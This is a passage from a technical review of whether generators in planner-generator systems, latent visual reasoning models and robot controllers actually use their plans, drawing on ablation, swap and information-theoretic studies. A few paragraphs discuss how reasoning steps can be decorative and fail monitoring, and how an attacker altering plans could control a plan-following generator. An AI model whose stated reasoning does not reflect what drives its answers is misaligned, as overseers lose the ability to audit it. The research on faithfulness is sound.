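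Part of the repair came from rescaling, which requires no backup component. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides its internal state by a measure of that state's size. Ablating a head often makes the state smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's contribution on average in many layers.

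They also found neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. In their example, an early component adds x to a word's score and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

In an October 2026 preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu extended this idea and argued that most compensation is already at work before any ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they would have had for the opposite statement, rather than deleting them. The contributions of 68 of the 81 downstream units they tested changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only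 when the signal is lost should stay flat at first and then jump. Of those units, 52 had been working against the signal.

The evidence is narrow because it comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose units whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also tested the GPT-2 Small circuit where others had first reported backup heads. Seven of the ten heads they could reach there followed the same straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the signal. If that result holds more widely, Mueller's comparison with a second rock fits these heads poorly, because they were already acting before the ablation.

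The removal test misses the plan's influence if the generator has a fallback, as generator A does. A component that always opposes the plan reduces its influence in ordinary use, so in that case the test gives the correct net effect. An experimenter can often tell which mechanism is present by measuring the effects of both inserting and removing the plan. With a complete fallback, inserting the plan has a large effect and removing it has none. In Rushing and Nanda's example of constant opposition, adding the early component to a run that lacked it would raise the score by 0.3x, and removing it lowers the score by the same amount. None of these studies ablated a plan from a separate planner, so they show that compensation happens inside language models but not how often it happens between modules.

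### Is a removable plan decorative?

Generator A works equally well without its plan, but a bad set of plans would still make all 100 of its answers wrong. One could define a plan as decorative whenever the system works equally well without it, whatever the generator did with it, and A's plan would then be decorative. People usually want to call a plan decorative to justify ignoring it, but under this definition the label would not justify that.

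Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, use a stricter test before calling a reasoning step decorative. They slightly alter the numbers in one of the steps a model writes before its answer, and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step is necessary, and once with the earlier steps also altered, to test whether it is sufficient. The step's score is the average size of the two changes, and they call the step decorative only if its score is close to zero.

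With the recipe in place of the earlier steps, this formula gives the allergy generator's plan a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. The score is 0.5, far above the researchers' cutoff of 0.005. Under the "both" rule, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0, so the score is again 0.5; a plan scores 0 only if the generator ignores it.

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also defines sufficiency and necessity separately. A chain of reasoning is sufficient to the extent that supplying it produces a correct answer where missing or faulty reasoning did not. A step is necessary to the extent that corrupting it makes a correct answer wrong, even when later steps can change in response.

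"Not needed" and "not used" are therefore different claims. A plan is not needed if the output is just as good without it, and not used if the output doesn't draw on the plan's content. Generator A uses a plan that it doesn't need. A generator can also need a plan without using its content. For example, a generator that always had a plan during training might produce nonsense when the plan is blank, yet work normally with any plan at all.

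An operator who wants to save money by switching off the planner needs to know whether the system can do without it, and a removal test is the right experiment for that. Switching the planner off leaves 90 correct answers with A or B but loses 9 with C. The operator doesn't have to know why A and B still answer correctly. Zhao and colleagues found that they could delete the lowest-scoring half of a model's reasoning steps with little loss of accuracy. They then trained a model on shortened reasoning, and on one set of mathematics problems the average length of its reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens (words or pieces of words) while accuracy stayed at 88%.

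How useful plans are for monitoring depends mainly on whether the generator uses them. A reviewer can predict A's answer from its plan and trace any wrong answer to the planner, but can't learn from B's plan how B reached its answer. Security also depends on whether the generator uses the plans, since an attacker who can alter them controls every answer from A, at most 10 from C and none from B.

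Zhao and colleagues raise a similar concern about monitoring, because over 30% of the steps that the large model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems scored below their cutoff. But their test leaves the original question in place, so a model might notice an altered number and recompute it from the question, even if it would have relied on the step had the number been right. A low score is therefore better evidence that the model can do without a step than that it never used the step.

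A reviewer who wants to block an output has to know both whether the generator follows the plan and whether it needs one. Suppose a user asks generator A for something harmful, and the reviewer notices the harmful content in the plan and deletes the plan. A then works from the question alone and may still write the harmful output. Replacing the plan with an instruction to refuse would be more effective, because A follows whatever plan it receives.

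## Why does training teach a generator to rely on the input instead of the plan?

Training usually scores a generator only on questions paired with their own plans. A generator that follows the plan and one that solves the problem itself can get the same score on these pairs, so the training data don't determine how the generator will respond to a swapped plan. Whether it comes to rely on the input or the plan depends on how much the plan adds to the input and which of the two is easier to use.

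### What a plan can add to the input

Conditional mutual information measures how much the plan P reveals about the target T, the answer in the training data, once the input X is known. It is a difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty:

I(T; P | X) = H(P | X) − H(P | X, T)

If the planner always produces the same plan for the same question, the question leaves no uncertainty about the plan. Both terms are then zero, so the plan adds no information about the target. The lowest loss any generator could reach from the question is therefore the same with or without the plan. The plan "60 × 3 = 180" saves the generator a multiplication, but the question already determines the result.

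A sampled plan adds information beyond the input only if several outputs are valid and the training plans are tied to the training answers. Suppose users ask for a morning train from Paris to Lyon, the 9:00 and the 10:00 are equally good, and the training answers are split evenly between them. If the planner picks a train at random, its plan matches the training answer only half the time, so it doesn't help predict that answer. If the designers instead extract each training plan from the answer, the plan identifies which train the answer suggests, which adds one bit of information (about 0.69 nats). Following the plan then lowers the training loss, and in later use a sampled plan can decide which train the generator suggests.

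### Which source the generator learns first

Training changes a network's weights in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient. With the standard loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, the gradient on that answer's logit has size 1 − p. If the generator already gives the correct answer, "180", a probability of 0.99 from the question alone, the gradient has size 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a generator that gives two answers equal probability. The gradient that would train the generator to use the plan is smaller by the same factor of 50.

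*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this with a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. In one arrangement, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal position. It then classified the points so well that almost no gradient remained for learning to use the vertical position.

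This mechanism favours whichever source the network learns to use first, which could be the plan. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) trained networks that each received two inputs, and many came to rely on one and ignore the other. When the two inputs were identical copies, neither copy had an advantage on average.

In a planner–generator system, the input and the plan are rarely equally easy to use. An off-the-shelf language model can already answer many questions from text, but a latent plan reaches it in an unfamiliar format, perhaps through a projector that is still untrained, so the question is easier to use. For a generator trained from scratch on complete written plans, the plan is easier to use, because copying "180" from it is easier than learning to multiply. Training should therefore favour the input mainly when the generator can already do much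 of the task.

Language models show a similar pattern when they can answer either from memory or from a document in the prompt. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on answers it already knew made it rely more on memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three common training datasets depended on the supplied context, which fits its hypothesis that training on such data makes models give less weight to the user's text. Both findings are only indirect evidence about plans, because the source competing with the prompt is the model's memory.

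### Posterior collapse in text autoencoders

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) describes an early version of this problem. The model was a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a sentence into a vector and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from that vector, one word at a time. During training, the decoder also received the correct previous words. In nearly all of the initial runs, it learned to predict each word from the previous ones and ignored the vector. Little gradient then reached the encoder, so the vector never became useful. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

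A variational autoencoder is also penalized for using its vector. Its total loss is the sum of the reconstruction loss for the sentence and a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for that sentence departs from a fixed default. The penalty is zero only if the vector carries no information about the sentence. To prevent collapse, Bowman and colleagues started the penalty at zero and raised it gradually, and they hid some of the previous words from the decoder. With these measures, the vector reduced the reconstruction loss on test sentences from 100 to 99, but the penalty was 2, so the total was worse than for a model without the vector. When they hid all the previous words, the vector reduced the reconstruction loss by 25 and the penalty was only 15.

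A planner–generator system can fall into the same loop if the generator's loss also trains the planner or the projector. A generator that ignores the plan gives those modules little gradient, so the plan stays hard to read. But an autoencoder is also penalized for using its vector. It can collapse even when the vector contains information about words the decoder hasn't yet seen, because the penalty for using that information exceeds the reduction in reconstruction loss. Planner–generator systems usually have no such penalty, so a plan that lowers reconstruction loss by 1 lowers the total loss by 1. Without a penalty, a plan that adds information always makes a lower loss possible, although training may be slow to find it. If the plan adds no information, the generator can reach the same lowest loss with or without it.

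### A robot controller that ignored its waypoints

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a generator of this kind in a robot. The planner lists waypoints, each with a target position, a gripper state and a duration. A controller turns the waypoints into movements, but it also receives the camera images and the instruction, and its training loss doesn't require it to use the waypoints.

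The researchers replaced each target position with the robot's current position. This changed the movements only 0.6% as much as redrawing the controller's random noise did, and success on long simulated tasks stayed at 91.0% over 500 episodes. A controller that followed its targets should have moved differently with these replacements, so a hidden fallback is an unlikely explanation for the null result. Swapping the main camera image changed the movements 281% as much as redrawing the noise, and adding four steps to the duration changed them 19% as much. The response to duration fits the information argument, since an image can show where an object is without showing how many steps the next segment should take.

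To make the controller respond to the target, the researchers gave the target a direct path into every layer. With no restrictions on this path, the imbalance reversed. The response to the target rose to 348%, but the response to images fell to 27% of its earlier level and the success rate to 15%. The distance to the target is roughly the sum of the movements the controller has to predict, so the controller could fit the training data while largely neglecting the images.

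They then added noise to the target during training, withheld it in 15% of cases and limited the new path to the early stages of generating each movement. Success rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 points. They trained each version only once, so the difference from 91.0% may be partly due to chance.

### The Generative Plan Latent

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (October 2026) tested the information argument more directly in *Reasoning as a Distribution* by changing how well the input predicted the plan. Their system, the Generative Plan Latent, outputs robot actions instead of text, and they ran it only in simulation.

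A pretrained robot model encodes the camera image and the instruction as a vector, c. A small network then turns c and random noise into a plan, such as the position of the object to pick up. Because of the noise, one scene can produce different plans. A second network converts the plan into eight vectors that the action module, or executor, receives alongside the image and instruction. The researchers extract the training plans from demonstrations, so each plan reflects the choice the demonstrator made.

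They propose what they call the redundancy principle: a plan should affect behaviour only if it carries information about the decision that the observation doesn't already supply. Their redundancy score measures how well the input predicts the decision:

redundancy = 1 − H(y|c)/ln m

Here y is the decision, such as which bowl to move, and m is the number of options. H(y|c) is the average of −ln p on held-out examples, where p is the probability that a simple classifier assigns to the actual decision from c. With two options, ln m is 0.693, so a classifier that always assigns each option a probability of 0.5 has H(y|c) = 0.693 and a score of 0. If it instead always assigns 0.9 to the actual decision, H(y|c) falls to 0.105 and the score rises to 0.85.

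The formula assumes that all options are equally common overall. If a demonstrator chose one of two bowls 90% of the time, the score could reach 0.53 even if the scene revealed nothing about the choice. An executor could still learn to guess that bowl without reading the plan.

### Changing only the demonstrations

The main test used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with instructions that didn't name the target. The older robot model π0 succeeded in 3 of 300 attempts under these instructions, so the researchers used π0.5, which succeeded in 140. They first trained on demonstrations of the model's own habits, which had a redundancy score of 0.47. With two bowls, a classifier gets that score if it gives the actual choice a probability of about 0.69. They then replaced these demonstrations with pairs that showed the same scene, one leading to each bowl, and the score fell to 0. They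 kept the executor's design, the benchmark and the training procedure the same, and used six training seeds for each set.

The steer range measures how far the executor followed its plan. The scene stayed fixed while the executor received a plan for either bowl 1 or bowl 2. The steer range is the share of episodes that reach bowl 1 with the plan for bowl 1, minus the share that reach bowl 1 with the plan for bowl 2. It resembles a mediated effect because the plan changes and the input doesn't.

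| | Habit demonstrations | Paired demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy score | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Reached bowl 1 when the plan was for bowl 1 | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Reached bowl 2 when the plan was for bowl 2 | 29.4% | 67.2% |
| Steer range when the robot grasped a bowl (95% interval) | 0.190 (0.146 to 0.235) | 0.646 (0.584 to 0.708) |
| Steer range over all episodes (95% interval) | 0.108 (0.083 to 0.136) | 0.425 (0.374 to 0.478) |
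| Loss in grasp rate from the plan interface | 0.250 | 0.274 |

After training on habits, the executor usually went to bowl 1 even when the plan was for bowl 2. The paired demonstrations increased the steer range in all six seeds, which is good evidence that the training data affect plan use. The pairs probably also gave the executor more practice at reaching bowl 2, which may explain some of the gain. Changing the wording of the instructions without changing the redundancy score did not affect steering.

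The plan interface lowered the grasp rate by about 25 points after habit training and 27 after paired training, so removing the redundancy didn't prevent the drop. The researchers had also preregistered four predictions about the effect sizes, and none came true.

A second experiment replaced the original scenes a quarter at a time, using six tasks and 360 episodes per condition. Among episodes with a grasp, the steer range was 0.236 with no scenes replaced, then rose to 0.444, 0.556, 0.596 and 0.640 with each additional quarter. The first quarter produced about half of the total gain. Over all episodes, the range peaked at 0.408 with three quarters replaced and fell to 0.378 with all replaced, but the intervals overlap widely.

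The score is less stable than these results. Three ways of estimating it gave 0.06, 0.23 and 0.14 for the original scenes. The method that gave 0.06 had given 0.47 in the main test, which covered ten tasks and included repeated attempts at the same scene. The score may therefore be useful for ranking datasets built in the same way, but a fixed cutoff for "redundant" would mean little.

Cercola and colleagues also ran two experiments outside LIBERO that changed the available information. In the first, they varied how evenly the demonstrations were split between two cubes. Sampled plans did worse than a single fixed plan when the demonstrations clearly favored one cube, and much better when the split was even. In the second, they hid the target object partway through the task. Keeping the plan made before the object disappeared raised success by up to 36 percentage points over unmodified π0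 and up to 28 over the same executor without its plan. There was no advantage when the object disappeared late or not at all.

### Plan dropout and conflicting commands

Cercola and colleagues omitted the plan from 15% of training examples in LIBERO and 40% in SimplerEnv, another robot simulator, so that the executor could still act without one. This plan dropout also strengthens the bypass, because only the image and instruction can reduce the loss on those examples. Hiding the input instead would train the executor to rely more on the plan.

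Even with 40% dropout, the executor grasped a cube in none of 48 attempts when the researchers removed its plan. Unmodified π0 succeeded in 5 of 48, and a version trained without plans succeeded in 6. The samples are small and the 95% intervals overlap (0 to 7.4% for the executor and 4.5 to 22.2% for unmodified π0), but the executor may have come to depend on its plan vectors even where the task doesn't require a plan.

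In SimplerEnv, the demonstrations were evenly split between two cubes, so the scene didn't determine the choice of cube. Steering the planner towards a requested cube raised the share of runs that followed the request from 0.48 to 0.94, with 96 episodes at each steering strength. Steering the actions directly had no reliable effect.

The researchers also compared plans with language commands, using one shared executor, three training seeds and 40 test layouts. The steer range was 0.54 for plans and 0.02 for the language method that grasped most reliably, although that method picked up a cube more often (50% of attempts, compared with 33%). Both commands identified the same cube, so a difference in information can't explain the gap in steer range. The executor had apparently learned to use plans but not language commands. When the two named different cubes, the plan decided the target in all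 240 runs, but this is limited evidence that plans dominate because language alone barely affected the choice.

The remaining experiments tested what sampling adds. In one task, a square object could be grasped from two directions at right angles. A planner trained to give one answer averaged them into a diagonal grasp that always missed. The sampling planner found both directions in every test layout, though 14% of its samples were invalid. In another task, grasps succeeded 90% of the time on one cube and 25% on the other. Using past results to choose among sampled plans worked as well as retraining the planner and took about 1/388 of the training computation.

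Even when each plan was two numbers learned from the robot's movements, rather than coordinates designed by people, the executor followed requests 78% of the time, compared with 50% for unmodified π0. The researchers reproduced the sampling, steering and feedback results in mazes. They also reproduced them partly in a third robot simulator, where they checked the robot's intended movements without running the full task.

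### When a redundant plan still helps

The information argument ignores limits on computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the encrypted text as from the original, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing. Decryption makes the message usable without adding information in the standard sense.

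They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. H_V(T|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when it predicts T from X. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend this to what a second source adds to the first. Applied to a plan, their measure is:

I_V(P → T | X) = H_V(T|X) − H_V(T|X, P)

An experimenter can estimate how much usable information the plan adds by training one predictor on the input with a blank plan and another on the input with the real plan, then subtracting the second predictor's loss from the first's. Suppose weak generators give the right answer to questions such as 47 × 83 a probability of 0.05 without a plan and 0.90 with a plan that contains the product. The plan then adds 3.00 − 0.11 = 2.89 nats of usable information, although I(T; P | X) is still zero. Unlike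 a removal test on a finished generator, this method never tests a predictor on a blank plan unless it was trained with one.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove that training on intermediate results can make an otherwise impractical task learnable. In one of their tasks, a network sees a string of bits and must determine whether half of them contain an odd or even number of ones, without being told which half. Gradient-based training can't learn this efficiently from the final answers alone, but it can when the training examples also include intermediate results, such as whether each pair of the relevant bits has an odd or even sum. The input bits determine these results, so the results are as redundant as a deterministic plan. The proof concerns a simple recurrent network that writes its own intermediate steps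 at test time, so it doesn't show that a generator with a separate planner will use redundant steps.

Cercola and colleagues' redundancy score also depends on the predictor used. If the options are equally common, the score equals the usable information that their simple classifier extracts from c, divided by ln m. If the executor can work out decisions that this classifier misses, the score will understate how redundant the plan is for that executor.

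How much usable information a plan adds to the input can depend on the generator. Berrayana and colleagues' small Llama generator could rarely solve the AIME problems without a plan, so a correct plan would add much usable information, even though each question fully determines its answer. A stronger generator might solve the same problems from the question alone, in which case further training on them would give it little gradient towards using the plan.

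## What happens when latent reasoning states are replaced and the image stays in view?

Some models that reason about images produce a series of vectors before they answer. When researchers replaced those vectors and left the image in view, accuracy usually changed by only a few points. This resembles blanking or swapping a plan while the language module can still see the raw input, but most of these models are a single network, not a planner and a separate generator.

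### How latent visual reasoning works

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. In latent visual reasoning, the model writes an opening marker and then, for several steps, feeds its internal state back in as its next input instead of converting it into a word. Each state it feeds back is a vector called a latent, and a model typically produces 6 to 12 of them. It then writes a closing marker and returns to text, often reasoning in words before it answers.

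The latents correspond to the plan, and the text after them corresponds to the output. The model can bypass the latents by attending directly to the image and the question, which stay available while it writes. The same weights produce both the latents and the answer, so training on answers can also change the latents. This makes planning and writing harder to separate than in a system with two modules, but an experimenter can still overwrite the latents and leave the image unchanged.

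During training, designers usually supply a helper image. If the question asks for the number on a distant bus, the helper image might be a close-up of the bus. An encoder turns the helper image into target vectors, which researchers call oracle latents, and the model learns to produce latents close to these targets and to answer correctly. Oracle latents aren't available in ordinary use because nobody supplies a helper image.

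### A mediated effect needs both links

An image affects the answer through the latents only if it changes the latents and that change alters the answer. If either condition fails, f01 equals f00 and the mediated effect is zero.

Both links, from question to plan and from plan to answer, can also be present without a mediated effect. Suppose a planner writes "60 × 3 = 180" for every train question but always copies the passenger's name correctly. The plan varies with the question, and the generator takes its number from the plan. But changing the speed has no mediated effect on the number, because only the name in the plan changes with the question. Separate tests of the two links can therefore rule out a mediated effect, but establishing one requires a plan swap.

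### Do the latents depend on the image?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both links in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. For the first, they gave 100 questions from five benchmarks to two general-purpose models, Monet and LVR, and spatial planning puzzles to Mirage, a model trained for specific tasks. They compared the latents using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Latents at the same position were highly similar even across different images and tasks, and the similarity grew with each step. The models' text and image vectors varied far more.

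Latents can be very similar and still carry information about the image. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their second numbers distinguish them. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves et al., 2026) tests for this information more directly, by trying to match each model's latents with the correct oracle latents on 300 questions from VisCoT, a dataset that marks the image region needed for each answer. For LVR, the closest match was correct 3.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance. The other models scored between 0.3% and 2.0%. LVR's latents seem to carry a little information about the image, but the first link is weak in all of these models.

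*Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MVH, a model with a stronger first link. Its training targets cover the whole image as well as the parts relevant to the question. Its latents for different examples had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for Monet and another model, ILVR. This makes MVH useful for testing the second link.

### Replacing the latents

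Li and colleagues replaced all of Monet's latents with one fixed vector. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3%, or one more correct answer out of 191. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on HR-Bench-4K and 0.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, two other tests of detailed perception. They tried more replacements on two training stages of Mirage, using noise with the same average and spread as the real latents.

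| Latents given to Mirage | Accuracy, stage 1 (%) | Accuracy, stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| One fixed vector | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Its own plus noise | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| Noise only | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| Near-zero values | 65.0 | 35.5 |

The near-zero values made the stage 2 model repeat itself. Replacing the latents with noise also removes their content but lowered the score by less than a point, so the large drop probably came from an unusual input disrupting the model rather than from lost information.

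Viveiros and colleagues tested four designs that differ mainly in how they make the target vectors. LVR selects the relevant part of the encoded full image, while LanteRn encodes the close-up separately. Monet learns from the internal states of a teacher model that has seen the close-up. ILVR produces several blocks of latents and takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of itself.

They replaced the latents with zeros, noise, or latents made from a region of an unrelated image, and also skipped them entirely. Using the unrelated region resembles a plan swap, because the latents have the normal format but describe the wrong picture. The table shows percent accuracy on VisCoT and on GQA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer. For LanteRn and Monet, it gives separate results after supervised training and after further reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct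 answers.

| Model | VisCoT, own latents | VisCoT, unrelated region | VisCoT, zeros | GQA, own latents | GQA, unrelated region | GQA, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanteRn, supervised | 78 | 78 | 79 | 79.2 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| LanteRn, RL | 83 | 82 | 82 | 81.2 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| LVR | 73 | 73 | 76 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Monet, supervised | 76 | 75 | 41 | 70.2 | 69.8 | 33.8 |
| Monet, RL | 83 | 81 | 85 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
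| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 59 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

LVR scored higher with no latents than with its own on both benchmarks (78% and 83.7%). ILVR produced latents for only 1.1% of the GQA questions, so its GQA results provide almost no evidence about them. Replacing the latents with zeros badly disrupted the supervised version of Monet, but replacing them with latents from an unrelated image lowered its score by a point or less. This version seems to depend on vectors of the usual kind without making much use of the information in them.

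The results were less consistent on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles unlike the models' training data. LVR improved from 20.0% to at least 30.4% with every replacement, while supervised Monet fell from 36.3% to 31.1% or lower. Always choosing the most common option would have scored 38.5%, so neither result is good evidence about reasoning.

Across VisCoT, V* and BLINK, another visual benchmark, every version of every model had at least one replacement for its latents that didn't significantly lower its accuracy. The models therefore don't need their own latents to reach their usual accuracy, but they may still use them, since other replacements could have lowered it.

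A model might also ignore latents from an unrelated image because they are obviously irrelevant. Guo and colleagues took latents from real runs on one multiple-choice question and inserted them into runs on another. The models then chose the first question's answer only 5.3% to 12.7% of the time. The researchers compare this with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, but that baseline is too high because the transferred answer is normally wrong for the new question. A model that ignored the transferred latents, got 70% of questions right and spread its errors evenly would choose that answer about 10% of the time. The models therefore seem to ignore the swap, even MVH, whose latents do vary with the input.

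Guo and colleagues also swapped latents between different questions about the same image and describe the rates as near or below chance. This result is less conclusive, because a rate near 25% would be well above what a model that ignored the latents should produce.

### Could the latents still contain the answer?

A model can fall back on the image, so replacing its latents can't by itself show whether they carried any information. Li and colleagues therefore tested what Monet could do with only its latents. They wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about different properties of the objects in the same image regions. From the latents alone, Monet did worse than models that guessed from the question text. With the image, it answered 23 of the 30 correctly (76.67%). The test is small, and it is somewhat harsh because latents made to identify a bus's number needn't record its colour.

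Guo and colleagues kept the original questions but blanked the image and inserted the latents that MVH had produced with the image in view. Accuracy was 84.5% with the image, 22.8% with neither the image nor the latents, and 27.6% with the inserted latents and no image. The latents recovered about 8% of the lost accuracy, but with only 58 questions, the 95% interval runs from −15% to 29%. MVH's latents are therefore unlikely to contain most of the visual evidence in a form the model can use, but they could contain some of it.

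The results were very different when Li and colleagues taught a model to describe the helper images in words. When a second model rewrote these descriptions to support a wrong conclusion, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. The comparison with Monet is uneven because the fixed vector used there did not favor any particular answer. Li and colleagues say their results concern current methods and are not a rejection of latent reasoning in general.

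### Training with the relevant region masked

Viveiros and colleagues tested whether the models would use better latents by giving them oracle latents on VisCoT. Accuracy rose by 0 to 4 points. LVR gained the most, rising from 73% to 77%, but it gained more from skipping the latents. Poor latents can't be the whole explanation if the models also make little use of good ones.

They suspected that the training data didn't require the models to use latents. A close-up of the bus contains nothing that isn't already in the full image. They trained one version of LanteRn with oracle latents and another with uninformative placeholder vectors, and both reached 79%. The oracle latents therefore seem to have added almost no usable information.

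They then masked the relevant region in the input image during training but still made the oracle latents from the unmasked close-up. In the bus example, the model would see a photograph with the bus hidden and could learn the bus's number only from the latents. In a second experiment, they masked nothing and used a harder task. The model saw shape B, a rotated version of shape A, and had to apply the same rotation to shape C and choose the result from four options. The helper image illustrated the rotation.

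| Latents given to LanteRn | Ordinary images (%) | Masked images (%) | Rotation puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| Latents from an unrelated helper image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Placeholders, in a model trained with them | 79 | 59 | 34 |

Masked training made the model rely on oracle latents. Replacing them lowered the score by 14 to 16 points with masked images but barely lowered it with ordinary images. The model with masked images and oracle latents also recovered most of the 20 points that separated the two placeholder versions. But the masking removed the part of the bypass that mattered, so this experiment doesn't show that a model trained this way would still use its latents if it could see the whole image. The experiment also depends on oracle latents, because the model can't make a close-up of a region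 it can't see.

The rotation puzzles are closer to a planner–generator system with an open bypass. The input shows everything needed to solve the puzzle, but the rotation is hard for the model to compute. The model used oracle latents when it received them, and latents for the wrong puzzle reduced its accuracy almost to the 25% expected from guessing. A model with a bypass can therefore still rely on latents when they provide information that is hard to compute from the input.

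The model still couldn't benefit from latents it made itself. It solved 33% of the puzzles with them, about the same as the version with placeholders. Latents strongly affected the model's answers, but the ones it made did not reflect the puzzle it was solving. Their average similarity across puzzles was 0.98, and matching them to the correct oracle latents worked no better than chance.

### Why do the latents have so little effect?

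Uninformative latents are part of the explanation. The close-ups in common training data add little information to the image, and the latents that models produce carry less information than the oracle latents. MVH shows that more varied latents aren't enough, because replacing their content still lowered average accuracy by only about one point.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* that when a model is trained both to match target latents and to answer correctly, the image offers a shortcut to the correct answer. To test the quality of the latents separately from the trained model's use of them, they saved latents from successive stages of training and gave them to the original model, which hadn't had that training. The original model's accuracy rose steadily as the latents came from later stages. The trained model's own accuracy fluctuated and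 was no better after 2,500 training steps than after 500.

This suggests that the latents became more useful, but the trained model didn't benefit from them. The latents may have given the original model details it hadn't yet learned to find in the image, which the trained model could find by itself. Comparing them with latents from unrelated images would show how much of the gain depended on the latents' content. Halving the weight on correct answers in training also improved accuracy at step 500, which fits the idea that the two goals compete.

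Zhang and colleagues also found that attention moved from the latents to the image during training, but attention is a poor measure of influence. Viveiros and colleagues found that 0.24% of the attention from LanteRn's answer words went to the model's own latents, but 1.43% went to the zeros that replaced them, which contain no information.

Some training methods block the shortcut by preventing the answer from attending to the image. The method in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) blocks this attention in the first stage of training and allows it again in the second, while the one in *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) gradually tightens the restriction.

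A third explanation is that latents help only during training, by improving the weights. Monet did much better on V* than its starting model, which scored 76.4%, and it kept that advantage when Li and colleagues replaced its latents. But the advantage may come from the training examples rather than the latents. Li and colleagues trained the same starting model on Monet's examples with a single placeholder in place of each helper image. The resulting model scored 82.7% on V*, the same as Monet in Li and colleagues' own run, even though Monet had also gone through reinforcement learning. Neither this comparison nor the one with LanteRn's placeholder version showed a benefit specific to latents, even during training.

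The markers around the latents can also matter. Guo and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly in normal use but got wrong when they disabled the whole latent section. When they kept the two markers with nothing between them, MVH and ILVR answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly, depending on the version and benchmark. Since the benefit disappears when the markers are removed, it can't come only from training. The markers may switch the model into a different mode, since both models focused on smaller parts of the image while producing latents. But directing attention to those parts worked no more reliably than directing it to equally small random areas.

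### Models whose answers do change

Monet is a possible exception to the null results. When Guo and colleagues replaced the content of its latents with zeros, noise or fixed vectors, average accuracy fell by 2.7 points in the supervised version and 2.4 in the RL version. These drops are small relative to an accuracy of about 67%, but larger relative to the RL version's 4.1-point gain over the original model. In Viveiros and colleagues' tests, using latents from an unrelated region lowered the RL version's accuracy by 2 points on VisCoT, 2 on BLINK and 3 on V*, while using zeros raised it on VisCoT and BLINK. This pattern would be expected if the model uses its latents slightly but can manage without them, although 3 points on V* is only about six questions.

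*UniVLR* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects. It turns written reasoning steps into pictures, combines them with the helper images, and trains the latents to match the result. The model then produces 12 latents and answers with no written reasoning in between. Replacing the latents with zeros lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2% on questions about several objects in very large images. The original model scored 51.8% on these questions, so the replacement removed most of the improvement over it.

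Repeating the first latent in every position lowered accuracy on single-object questions from 78.8% to 73.0%. The original model scored 80.3% on these questions, so the drop can't be the loss of an earlier improvement. The repeated vector may have disrupted the model. Each set contains only 100 samples, and all the replacements were zeros, noise or repetition. Inserting latents from another question would show whether the answers depend on the latents' content.

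*Oddin* (2026) describes a model that draws its answer as an image. Hiding the latents while the model drew the final image reduced its accuracy. In a task with spinning objects, hiding the later latents reduced accuracy more than hiding the earlier ones, and the latents that mattered most differed between tasks. This suggests that the model used particular latents to draw the image, since the effects of a general disruption would be less likely to vary by latent and task.

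## Do language models follow a written plan when they can also see the input?

Written plans are easier to test than latent ones, because an experimenter can change a single word and know how the answer should change. In such tests, language models often follow the edited plan, but much less reliably when they can get the answer from the input. Other experiments add a plan and measure accuracy, which doesn't show how much a model relies on the plan, since a plan can change many answers without improving them.

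### Editing the plan and keeping the input

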